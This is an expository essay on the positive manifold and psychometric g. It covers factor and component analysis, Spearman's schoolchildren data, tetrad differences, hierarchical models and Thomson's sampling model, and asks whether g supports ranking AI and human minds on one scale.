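# The positive manifold and psychometric g as evidence for a single dimension of intelligence

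## What test correlations are and what a general factor is

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary will more often than not also be above average at arithmetic, memorising lists or fitting shapes together. Across people, scores on all the tests in a varied set correlate positively with one another. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is one of the most replicated results in psychology. They summarise it in a single number computed from the scores, called the general factor, or *g*.

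The pattern matters outside psychology because calling one mind more intelligent than another assumes that both can be placed on the same scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe how common this assumption is in discussions of AI. One of their examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 placed existing machines far below a "human baseline" and imagined later ones reaching that baseline and then the combined level of all humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the assumption. According to The New Atlantis, the writer Kevin Kelly does too, holding that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence is not a single dimension. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that some of the difficulties with the assumption would ease if a measurable general intelligence underlay performance in many domains. The correlations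 among human test scores are the usual evidence that something like this exists.

### Correlations and the first component

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute one, a researcher converts each raw score to a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) it lies above or below the group's average. The correlation is the average, across people, of the product of each person's two standard scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 a high score on one test goes with neither a high nor a low score on the other. At 0.5, if the scores follow a bell curve, a person who is above average on one test has a two-in-three chance of being above average on the other. The first score also accounts for a quarter of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the second.

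A test battery is a set of different tests that the same people take. The correlations between the tests form a square table, or matrix, with one row and one column per test and a 1 in each cell that pairs a test with itself. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between a wide range of human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, so a small battery in which every pair of tests correlates at 0.5 is a fair model of a real one.

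Principal component analysis of four such tests finds the weighted sum of their standard scores that varies most across people. Larger weights would always increase the variance, so by convention the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the best weight is 1/2 for each test. Each test then contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 1, or 0.25, to the variance of the sum, which makes 1 for the four tests. Each of the six pairs of tests contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.5, also 0.25, which makes 1.5 for the six pairs. The total variance is 2.5.

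That number, 2.5, is the first eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one component, measured in units of a single test's variance. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent. The researcher then finds the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the components already found, and repeats this until there are as many components as tests. Here the other three components each have an eigenvalue of 0.5, or 12.5 per cent of the variance. If the four tests were uncorrelated, all four eigenvalues would be 1 and the first component would account for 25 per cent, the same share as a single test.

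Adding tests to a battery lowers the first principal component's share of the variance, even when the correlations stay the same. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 55 per cent with ten tests and 52.5 per cent with twenty, and it approaches 50 per cent as more are added. Percentages from batteries of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent for human batteries.

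### Components and factors

Factor analysis starts with a model in which each standard score has two parts: a multiple of a variable that all the tests share, and a remainder that is specific to that test and unrelated to the remainders of the others. The shared variable is the factor, and the multiple is the test's loading on it. The factor can't be observed, so the analyst infers the loadings from the correlations. If two tests share only this one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. In the four-test battery, the loadings must all be equal and any two must multiply to 0.5, so each is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance in each test and in the battery as a whole.

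The component's 62.5 per cent is higher because the component is a sum of actual scores, including their remainders. Each test correlates about 0.79 with the component, partly because the test is included in it. With four unrelated tests, the first component still accounts for 25 per cent of the variance, while a factor analyst finds nothing shared and reports no factor.

In the textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, Revelle built a correlation matrix for six tests from a single factor, with loadings from 0.9 down to 0.4, and then ran both a factor analysis and a principal components analysis on it. Factor analysis recovered the loadings to the last printed decimal, and the factor accounted for 45 per cent of the variance. The first principal component accounted for 52 per cent and gave the weakest test a loading of 0.50 instead of 0.4. Intelligence researchers nonetheless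 treat the two as nearly interchangeable. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, the ideal index of general intelligence is the first component or the first factor of a battery of diverse tests. Either one is called psychometric *g* when it is meant purely as a statistical summary.

### Why positive correlations always yield a general factor

When all the correlations in a battery are positive, the first component must give every test a positive weight. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance for a fixed sum of squared weights. That variance comes from the individual tests, whose contributions are positive whatever the signs of their weights, and from pairs of tests, each of which contributes twice the product of the two weights and the correlation between the tests. Suppose the weight for arithmetic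 is negative and all the others are positive. Every pair that includes arithmetic then reduces the variance. Reversing the sign of arithmetic's weight turns those reductions into increases and leaves the other contributions unchanged, so the original weights did not maximize the variance. A weight of zero doesn't maximize it either, because a small positive weight would add more variance through the pairs than would be lost by shrinking the other weights to keep the sum of squares fixed.

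By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a matrix with only positive entries has a single largest eigenvalue, and the weights in the corresponding eigenvector all have the same sign. Krijnen (2004), in *Positive Loadings and Factor Correlations from Positive Covariance Matrices*, proved a matching result for factor models, including hierarchical models, which have a general factor above several group factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, that are each shared by only some of the tests.

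Reporting that every test in a battery loads positively on *g* therefore adds no evidence beyond the report that the tests all correlate positively. In the essay *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) compares finding a general factor among positively correlated tests to listing large square numbers and finding that none of them is prime.

The theorem does not determine how much larger the first component is than the others, and the difference varies between batteries. Four invented batteries of four tests each show the range.

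| Correlations among the four tests | First eigenvalue | Share of variance | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1.0 | 25% | 1.0 |
| All 0.1 | 1.3 | 32.5% | 0.9 |
| All 0.5 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 0.5 |
| Two pairs: 0.8 within a pair, 0.35 between pairs | 2.5 | 62.5% | 1.1 |

The battery of two pairs might contain two verbal tests and two spatial ones. Its average correlation is 0.5, and its first component is exactly as large as in the battery where every correlation is 0.5. But its second component accounts for more variance than a single test and contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial ones. Two people with the same total could therefore have quite different profiles, and one number would describe them less well. Krakauer gauges this by the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, which is 5 when all the correlations are 0.5 and about 2.3 in the battery of two pairs.

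Researchers disagree about how impressive a large first factor is. Shalizi filled correlation matrices for five imaginary tests with random numbers between 0 and 1, discarded the mathematically impossible matrices, and found that a single factor accounted for an average of 47 per cent of the variance across a thousand tries. With random numbers between 0 and 0.5, the average was 29 per cent. By his account, *g* generally accounts for about a third of the variance in real test batteries, so random positive correlations can produce a first factor about as large.

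This comparison is weaker than it looks. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average about a half, which is also roughly the average correlation among human tests, and the simulation mainly confirms that the share of variance follows from the average correlation. It doesn't explain why the average among human tests is so far above zero, since correlations of 0.1 would satisfy the theorem equally well. Shalizi's partial answer is that psychologists validate new tests by showing that they correlate with old ones, so a battery is in part a selection of tests that correlate. But he also concedes that nearly any battery of mental abilities, skills and knowledge will show positive correlations.

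One factor accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in his first random matrix, which many researchers would consider a good result. Yet the loadings implied a correlation of 0.52 between the first and fifth tests, when the actual value was 0.24, and a standard test of fit rejected the one-factor model. A large first factor can therefore miss a good deal of the structure in the correlations. Its share of the variance is not enough to establish that the later factors in a real battery are weak, which would be a separate finding.

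### Causes and indices

A general factor can relate to the tests in two different ways. On the reflective reading, it is a cause that the scores reflect. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a set of mediocre thermometers. Someone who reads them all at many times and places and then runs a factor analysis will find one factor, temperature. It exists apart from the thermometers and makes their readings rise and fall together.

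On the formative reading, the factor is an index calculated from the scores. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, liken it to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which rises because share prices rise and does not cause them to rise. Shalizi's example is a set of ten measurements on different models of car. The leading component has positive weights on price, weight, horsepower, length and most of the rest, with a negative weight only on gas mileage, so it essentially distinguishes large cars from small ones. That is useful to know about a car, but no single part of the car produces it.

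The choice between the readings affects what researchers do. If *g* is a cause, tests are interchangeable instruments, a better or longer battery measures the same thing more exactly, and it makes sense to look for *g* in the brain or the genes. If *g* is an index, a new test changes the index itself, and no set of tests is uniquely right. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude that the best index would then be the one that best predicts whatever people want to predict, such as success at school or work. Looking for the gene or brain area behind *g* would be as fruitless as looking for the place in the body where health is located, though particular abilities, such as working memory, might still have identifiable mechanisms.

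Principal components are formative because they are sums of scores. The factor model is reflective in form, so in Revelle's diagrams the arrows run from the factor to the tests. A good fit shows that the correlations are the ones a common cause would produce, but it does not establish that such a cause exists. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) quotes the statistician David Bartholomew on both sides of the question. He thought that positive correlations make a prima facie case for an underlying variable, but added that some other mechanism could have produced them.

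*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people take two different and varied test batteries, the two *g* factors correlate highly and rank the people in much the same order. This shows that *g* is not an accident of one battery. It is poor evidence for the reflective reading, in which *g* is a cause of the scores, because two broad share indices with different companies in them also tend to rise and fall together. The review calls the source of the covariation a mystery.

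### Three claims about *g*

Arguments from test scores to a scale of intelligence tend to conflate three claims. The summary claim is that, within a given population, one number summarises differences in test scores well. The common-cause claim is that a single ability or property of the brain produces the correlations between tests. The cross-kind claim is that the dimension psychologists find within one kind of mind can also rank minds of different kinds.

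The summary claim does not entail the common-cause claim, because the same correlations can arise without a single cause. For example, different tests can draw on many of the same independent processes, or growth in one ability can promote growth in others. The common-cause claim also does not entail the cross-kind claim, because whatever makes one person score higher than another need not be what separates people from chimpanzees or machines.

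Psychologists have long distinguished the summary claim from the common-cause claim. Van der Maas and colleagues regard *g* as well established as a psychometric construct but much more controversial as a psychological one, and Krakauer applies the same distinction to AI. The step to other kinds of mind has had less attention. An article titled *general intelligence* on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors an online forum on reasoning and AI, uses the invention of the aeroplane as an analogy. An inventor needs to know how birds stay up at all, and a "Fly-Q" that accurately predicts which pigeons turn more tightly than others would not explain that.

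The same difficulty arises within a single person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, accept that a factor can cause differences between people, but argue that in models of such differences the causal relation does not carry over to the individual. Differences in *g* might explain why two people score differently even if neither person has a separate thing called *g* that works out the answers. To learn what goes on inside one mind, a researcher has to model the processes in that mind. Comparing people is not enough, and comparing species or machines is even less adequate.

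Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the point to IQ tests, on which language models can already score above the human average. In people, doing well on these tests may well go with a wider set of abilities, which would make a high score a reasonable sign of those abilities. But we can't use correlations among humans to infer whether a language model with the same score has them too.

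## Spearman's schoolchildren and a century of repeat findings

The modern case for *g* starts with Charles Spearman's study of English schoolchildren. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he reported tests on 123 people and argued that a single mental function is involved in all intellectual work.

Spearman wanted to know whether simple acts of perception, such as telling two notes apart, are related to what people ordinarily call intelligence. Some earlier researchers had concluded that they are not. Clark Wissler had found that Columbia University students' laboratory scores correlated at only 0.06, on average, with their standing in their courses. Spearman replied that university students are a selected group who differ less in ability than schoolchildren do. He also thought the testing was careless, because Columbia staff took three students at a time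 through 22 tests in 45 minutes while also recording the shape of their noses and ears.

### The schools and the tests

Most of Spearman's subjects came from two schools. One was a village school in Berkshire, within 100 yards of his house, where he tested the 24 oldest children individually and 36 younger ones as a group. The other was a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. He also tested 26 adults.

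Spearman measured three senses. He tested pitch by plucking a single-stringed instrument twice and asking which note was higher. He tested light with cards printed in finely graded greys, and weight with cartridges that looked identical. In the individual tests, he narrowed the difference until the child was right about eight times in ten, and recorded that difference as the child's threshold.

No practical intelligence test existed yet, so Spearman relied on rankings. In the village, he had the children ranked for cleverness in school, and the two oldest children each ranked the others for common sense outside it. In the preparatory school, he used examination results in four subjects. He adjusted these for age by comparing each boy's rank in the school with his rank by age. One subject, "English", covered every lesson taught in English, including history, geography and scripture.

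Among the 24 older village children, all nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, with an average of 0.38. Among the younger children, however, pitch discrimination correlated at −0.25 with the schoolmaster's grading, and this became +0.41 only after Spearman corrected it for measurement error and age. He put little weight on this series, but it shows how much his corrections could change a correlation.

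His best-known table comes from the preparatory school. He tested 33 boys on pitch there, found that music lessons made a large difference, and kept only the 22 boys who were taking them. Spearman reported these correlations, before any correction for measurement error:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
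| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they shrink almost without exception from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this ordering a hierarchy. The pattern supports the summary claim for these boys, but 22 is a very small sample. Spearman put the probable error of the pitch correlations at 0.03, but by modern methods, a correlation of 0.65 among 22 people is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.84.

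### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Random errors in a test weaken its correlations with everything else. Spearman's remedy, which psychologists still use, needs two independent measurements of each quantity. The correlation between the two measurements is the test's reliability, the share of its variance that is not random error. A score correlates with the error-free quantity by the square root of that share. The observed correlation between two tests is therefore the true correlation multiplied by both square roots, and dividing by them recovers the true value:

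true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Spearman checked the formula with a shooting test in which a man and a woman each fired repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives 1.0, as it should when both people are aiming at the same thing.

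Spearman then treated the three senses as three attempts to measure one "General Discrimination", and the village rankings as attempts to measure one "General Intelligence". The senses correlated with one another at an average of 0.25, the two kinds of ranking at 0.55, and the senses with the rankings at 0.38. His formula raised this last correlation to about 1, and he concluded that what the senses have in common is also what the forms of intelligence have in common.

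This result is fragile. The formula treats everything specific to one sense as error, and the answer depends heavily on the 0.25, which comes from 24 children. If that figure had been 0.35, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87. Deary, Bell and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory discrimination and intelligence*, tested the claim on a similar sample of schoolchildren and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two general factors. When they reanalysed another team's published data, the correlation was 0.68. The relation looks strong, but 0.68 is well below the correlation of 1 expected if the two factors were identical.

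Spearman also had no repeat measurements for his pitch test. He assumed its reliability was 0.64, the agreement he had calculated between the two village children who ranked the others for common sense. That assumption raised the correlation between pitch and overall school performance from 0.68 to 0.87.

Some of his figures were also wrong. In *Spearman's original computation of g*, Raymond Fancher (1985) found a faulty ranking in the published data: the village list for cleverness ranks two children 6th and nobody 16th. *Spearman's School data*, an online reanalysis, restores the missing rank and gets correlations that differ from both Spearman's and Fancher's. It puts the agreement between the two common-sense rankings at 0.73 instead of 0.64, which lowers the correlation between pitch and school performance from 0.87 to 0.82.

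The recalculated correlations between senses and rankings still average 0.39, so the main finding from the village holds. But pitch and light correlate at −0.02, an exception to the positive manifold that Spearman's average for the three senses doesn't show.

### Tetrads and the two-factor theory

From these results Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that everything else in each activity is specific to it. This became his two-factor theory, in which every test score combines the general factor *g* with a factor specific to that test. In 1904 he declined to say what the shared function was. Later, according to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, he sometimes equated *g* with "mental energy", a claim that the scores have a common cause.

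The two-factor theory goes beyond the existence of a general factor and makes a prediction that can fail. If *g* is all that four tests share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Write the loadings as a1, a2, a3 and a4, and the correlation between tests 1 and 3 as r13. Then:

- r13 × r24 = (a1 × a3) × (a2 × a4)
- r14 × r23 = (a1 × a4) × (a2 × a3)

Both lines multiply the same four loadings, so r13 × r24 − r14 × r23 must be zero. Psychologists call this quantity a tetrad difference. Testing whether it is zero requires no estimate of the loadings, which made the test practical before computers. Spearman (1927) set out the proof of the two-factor theory in a mathematical appendix to *The Abilities of Man*.

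In the 1904 table, for example, let classics be test 1, English test 2, pitch test 3 and music test 4. The tetrad difference is 0.66 × 0.51 − 0.63 × 0.54, or −0.004, which is close to zero. The table's six rows give 45 tetrads. Their average distance from zero is about 0.04, and the largest, from French, English, mathematics and pitch, is 0.11.

The invented battery of two verbal and two spatial tests has correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.35 between pairs. One of its tetrads is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.52, so a single factor cannot account for its correlations.

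The preparatory-school table passes the test, but the test is weak with only 22 boys. Chance alone would typically move a tetrad by about 0.1, enough to hide a modest second factor. Vanishing tetrads also don't prove a single cause, because the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small independent causes can produce the same pattern. *A gaggle of g's* notes in its account of his dispute with Spearman that Thomson still accepted factor analysis as a way of describing data.

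### Group factors and layers of ability

Spearman had already found an exception to his theory. In the preparatory school, two Latin exercises correlated at 0.66 with each other, two French exercises at 0.71, and the Latin with the French at 0.59. After correction, what the Latin exercises shared correlated at only 0.86 with what the French ones shared. The exercises in each language therefore had something in common that those in the other language lacked. Spearman attributed such cases to comparing activities that were too similar.

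The American psychologist Louis Thurstone made group factors the centre of his theory. *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (Revelle, 2024) credits him with introducing matrix algebra to the subject and extending Spearman's single factor to several. For *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), Thurstone gave 56 tests to students in Chicago and described their scores with seven group factors, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory. He did not include a general factor. On this view, a total score is only an average of distinct abilities.

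This objection counts against Spearman's version of the summary claim, in which one number captures everything the tests share. But the group factors themselves correlate. In the battery of two verbal and two spatial tests, Thurstone's approach would give one verbal and one spatial factor. The correlation between those factors is 0.35 divided by 0.8, or 0.44, so people with high verbal ability also tend to have high spatial ability. Thurstone later found such correlations in schoolchildren and accepted that a second factor analysis, of the group factors, could yield a general factor above them.

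The largest test of this arrangement came from John Carroll (1993). For *Human Cognitive Abilities*, he reanalysed more than 460 datasets with one consistent set of methods. Earlier researchers had used different tests, different samples and different rules for extracting factors, so a common procedure was the only way to see which factors kept coming back. His results led him to a model with three layers:

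- Narrow abilities, each tied to a particular kind of task, make up the lowest layer.
- Eight broad abilities stand above them. Gottfredson, in *g Theory*, lists these as fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised ability (acquired knowledge and verbal skill), memory, retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and two kinds of speed.
- The general factor stands alone at the top.

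Later researchers combined Carroll's layers with the broad abilities that Raymond Cattell and John Horn had proposed. Many test publishers now design their batteries around the resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Horn never accepted the general factor at the top, but *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's factor at its peak.

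Carroll's work strongly supports a revised summary claim that one number captures a large part of the differences between people, and several more are needed for the rest. It adds less support to the common-cause claim, because positive correlations between the broad factors already guarantee a general factor above them. Revelle calls factors "convenient fictions" that are one way to organise a table of correlations, and warns psychologists against treating them as things in the head.

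### The same factor from different tests and countries

If *g* depended on which tests a psychologist chose, different batteries would give different general factors. Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this in *Just one g*. They gave 436 adults three batteries based on different ideas about mental ability and extracted a general factor from each. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

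Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008) repeated the exercise in *Still just 1 g* with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The batteries' general factors correlated at 0.95 or higher, except for the one from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four similar reasoning tasks. Its correlations with the others were as low as 0.77.

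These correlations are between factors in a statistical model that removes the error and peculiarities of individual tests, so actual scores on two batteries agree less closely. Still, the studies counter the complaint that every battery has its own *g*, which strengthens the summary claim considerably.

These findings do not establish the common-cause claim, since broad indices agree with one another too. The exception does not settle the matter either, because four similar tasks are a poor measure of a general ability and also a poor sample for averaging over many abilities. Even researchers who work with *g* disagree about how to model it. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, include a model with paths running from 20 subtests to *g*, which makes *g* an index of the scores.

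Most of the early evidence came from Europe and North America, where children attend similar schools and grow used to tests. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham therefore studied samples from other countries in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019). They ran the same kind of factor analysis on each of 97 samples, with 52,340 people in total. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 samples. The other 26 had several factors, but 23 of them produced one general factor when the correlations between those factors were analysed. The first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, much as in Western samples.

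This result makes it hard to maintain that the positive manifold is found only in Western societies, and the summary claim now covers a wide range of human populations. The result does not place those populations on one scale, because Warne and Burningham analysed each sample separately, and a test can have a strong general factor in two countries even if language or schooling makes one of its questions harder in one of them. The result also does not bear on the cross-kind claim, because every sample was human.

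### The argument for one underlying ability

Psychologists who infer a single ability rely on several kinds of evidence. In *The g Factor*, Arthur Jensen (1998) emphasised that tests that look unrelated load on the same factor, and that a test's loading helps predict how strongly its scores relate to outside measures such as reaction time. Both findings would be surprising if *g* reflected only the content of the questions. Gottfredson, a sociologist by training, builds on Jensen's work. She describes *g* as a very general capacity to reason, solve problems and learn from experience, and traces its effects from genes and the brain to the structure of occupations.

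An important part of the case for g is that it predicts later achievement. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary, Steve Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children for five years. A general factor from tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from national examinations at 16, so the two shared about two-thirds of their variance.

The figures for work are lower and more disputed. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Employers can rate only the people they hire, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants, so researchers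 adjust the correlation upwards. Much of the difference between the two figures comes from this adjustment, which Sackett and colleagues argued had been much too large in earlier work. A correlation of 0.31 is useful to an employer choosing among many applicants, but it leaves about 90 per cent of the variance in performance unexplained.

Specific abilities add some accuracy to these predictions. Gottfredson grants that spatial ability improves prediction in the visual arts and the hard sciences, but holds that *g* accounts for most of the predictive power of broad test batteries unless the people tested are already highly selected.

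Gottfredson acknowledges that a test may predict an outcome without measuring its cause, so prediction alone cannot establish the common-cause claim. A school-leaver's average mark, for example, predicts later marks but does not cause them. She therefore looked for evidence in the work itself, running a factor analysis on the characteristics of occupations instead of those of workers. She found that jobs differ mainly in how much complex information they require people to process. By her account, a higher *g* gives people a larger advantage as tasks become more complex and as they have to work more independently, whereas many sociologists had assumed that intelligence helps people to get good jobs but not to do them well.

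This makes it more plausible that *g* matters because of what the work requires and is more than a mark of family privilege. But a job that demands complex thinking may draw on memory, reasoning, knowledge and attention together. An index of those abilities would predict job performance, and would predict it better in jobs that required more of them.

Gottfredson's account of the brain is compatible with this reading. She reports that differences in *g* involve very many genes and features spread throughout the brain, and calls *g* an emergent property of the brain working as a whole. This differs considerably from Spearman's mental energy, a single quantity behind every performance. She also uses *g* to mean variation within a population of people, so her evidence does not support using the same dimension to rank other kinds of mind.

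## Thomson's dice: a general factor from many independent causes

Spearman took the orderly pattern of correlations in his school data as proof that all mental tests share one function. Godfrey Thomson, in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), produced the same pattern with dice. None of his dice counted towards more than half of the tests, so nothing in the experiment corresponded to a general ability. Thomson's experiment was the first sampling model, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes.

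Thomson and Spearman both accepted group factors, but Spearman had argued that these could not produce a hierarchy. If a battery's tests fall into three families, each with its own group factor, correlations are high within a family and low outside it. Two tests from different families have their high correlations in different rows of the table, so their columns tend to correlate negatively. With a general factor and no group factors, every column is a multiple of every other, so any two columns correlate perfectly.

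Thomson noticed that this argument assumes no test belongs to two families. If one factor enters tests a, b and c and another enters c, d and e, the families overlap at c. With enough such overlaps, the columns of the correlation table can correlate almost perfectly with each other.

### Ten tests made of dice

Dice can produce two correlated scores. A person throws a handful of dice and adds up the spots, then leaves some of the dice on the table, throws fresh ones alongside them, and adds up all the spots again. The dice left on the table count in both totals, so over many repetitions a high first total tends to go with a high second one. In a well-known demonstration by the biologist W. F. R. Weldon, half the dice stayed on the table and the correlation was one half.

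Thomson worked out the general case. Each die adds the same amount of variance to a total, and only the shared dice make two totals vary together. The correlation is therefore:

shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second test)

Two of his ten tests, d and e, used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common. Their correlation is 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.244.

The full design had 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each, like Spearman's specific factors. The other 36 were group factors, each shared by two to five tests, with only three shared by five. The single-test dice were unevenly spread, with none in tests a and b, 14 in test f and 24 in the last test. The early tests therefore consisted largely of shared dice and correlated highly with one another, while the later ones consisted mostly of single-test dice and hardly correlated at all. This gave the table of correlations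 the same slope as Spearman's.

Thomson calculated a second table with a true general factor, in which 19 dice counted towards all ten tests and each of the other dice counted towards only one. The correlations in the two tables differ by an average of only 0.016. Tests d and e correlate at 0.236 in the table with a general factor and at 0.244 in the table without one. For e and f the figures are 0.073 and 0.093, and for the last two tests 0.016 and 0.034. Thomson estimated that a researcher would need more than a thousand test-takers to even begin to guess which table a set of scores came from, whereas Spearman's best-known table came from 22 boys.

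Thomson and his students then threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, 5,220 in all, and he treated the totals as marks in ten school tests. He applied Spearman's criterion, which correlated the columns of the table of correlations between tests with one another and corrected for sampling error. A result near 1 indicated a general factor, though the correction could push values above 1. The criterion excluded columns whose entries varied too little to be trusted, which left four pairs, with results of 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.11. On a stricter version of the criterion, the average was 1.01.

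All four pairs came from the first four tests. Further down the table, chance had obscured the pattern, and a few correlations were slightly negative. The criterion therefore applied to only one corner of the table. But Thomson pointed out that few columns usually qualified in real data either, and that most of the cases Spearman had listed involved no more than 36 people.

### What Thomson concluded

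Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors, so the cases Spearman had collected did not show which was present. Since tests correlate, there must be group factors, a general factor or both. If there is no general factor, the group factors probably overlap in a complicated way. Thomson warned readers not to infer that general ability is a fiction. He considered its existence "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

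Thomson's dice example undermines one argument for the common-cause claim but does not affect the summary claim, because a single number would also summarise the dice totals reasonably well.

Spearman replied in the same issue. He called the paper clever and interesting but thought it likely to cause "grave misunderstanding" (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008, *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike*). Judging by Thomson's answer, Spearman's main complaint was that Thomson had arranged the factors in advance to get the result he wanted. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but argued that it and many others like it would pass Spearman's criterion, so passing could not prove that a general factor was present.

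That answer is logically correct, because one counterexample refutes a claim of proof. But Spearman's complaint has some force as a matter of probability. If only rare and carefully chosen arrangements of group factors produced hierarchies, finding hierarchies repeatedly in real data would still favour a general factor. Thomson needed to show that a hierarchy could arise without carefully chosen group factors.

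### The bonds model

In the later version of his theory, Thomson imagined the mind as a large pool of small, independent elements, which he called bonds. He never settled what a bond was, but allowed that some might be inherited and others due to education. Each test draws on some fraction of the bonds, selected at random.

Suppose there are N bonds. One test uses a fraction p of them and another a fraction q, so the tests use pN and qN bonds. Because the draws are independent, a fraction q of the first test's bonds will on average also belong to the second, and the expected overlap is pqN. The dice formula then gives:

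correlation = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

The size of the pool cancels out, leaving a correlation of √(pq), which equals √p × √q. Each correlation is therefore a product of two numbers, one for each test. A single general factor produces correlations of exactly this form, with √p and √q as the loadings. So the tetrad differences that Spearman used to test for a general factor vanish on average, even though the bonds are all independent of one another.

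Take four tests that draw on a pool of 1,000 bonds:

| | Bonds used | Loading | Correlation with test 2 | Correlation with test 3 | Correlation with test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 810 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | 640 | 0.8 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | 490 | 0.7 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Test 4 | 360 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

One of the tetrad differences is 0.63 × 0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56, which is zero, and so are the others. These correlations are averages over many possible draws. Tests 2 and 4 share about 230 bonds on average, and a single draw typically differs from that by about 7, which changes the correlation by only 0.015. With a pool of 50 bonds, the typical error in the correlation would be about 0.07. The tetrad differences in a single draw are therefore typically closer to zero when there are more bonds.

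The model also reproduces the average correlation in human batteries. If each of ten tests uses a random half of the pool, every pair correlates at about 0.5, even though only about one bond in a thousand enters all ten tests.

Thomson came to treat this as more than a counterexample. In 1920 he called hierarchical order the natural order among correlation coefficients, provided that their causes are left to chance (quoted in Tredoux, 2025). The change of attack exasperated Spearman. He complained in his autobiography that his opponents had first denied that hierarchies occurred, and that Thomson was now telling him they could hardly fail to occur and so had no real significance (quoted in Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew).

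### Shalizi's eleven tests

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi repeated the experiment on a computer, simulating 11 tests, the number in a widely used intelligence battery for adults. He created a pool of 500 abilities that any test could share. For each test he drew two random numbers between 1 and 500. The first determined how many of the shared abilities the test used, and the second how many additional abilities it had to itself. The first run involved 2,766 independent and equally variable abilities, only three of which entered all 11 tests.

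Shalizi simulated 1,000 people with random values for every ability, then added those values up into test scores with a little measurement error. One factor accounted for 47.8 per cent of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.416 to 0.955, and a standard test of fit did not reject a single factor. Over a thousand repeats with new random values, the factor accounted for an average of 29 per cent of the variance, not far below the third that Shalizi considers typical of real test batteries.

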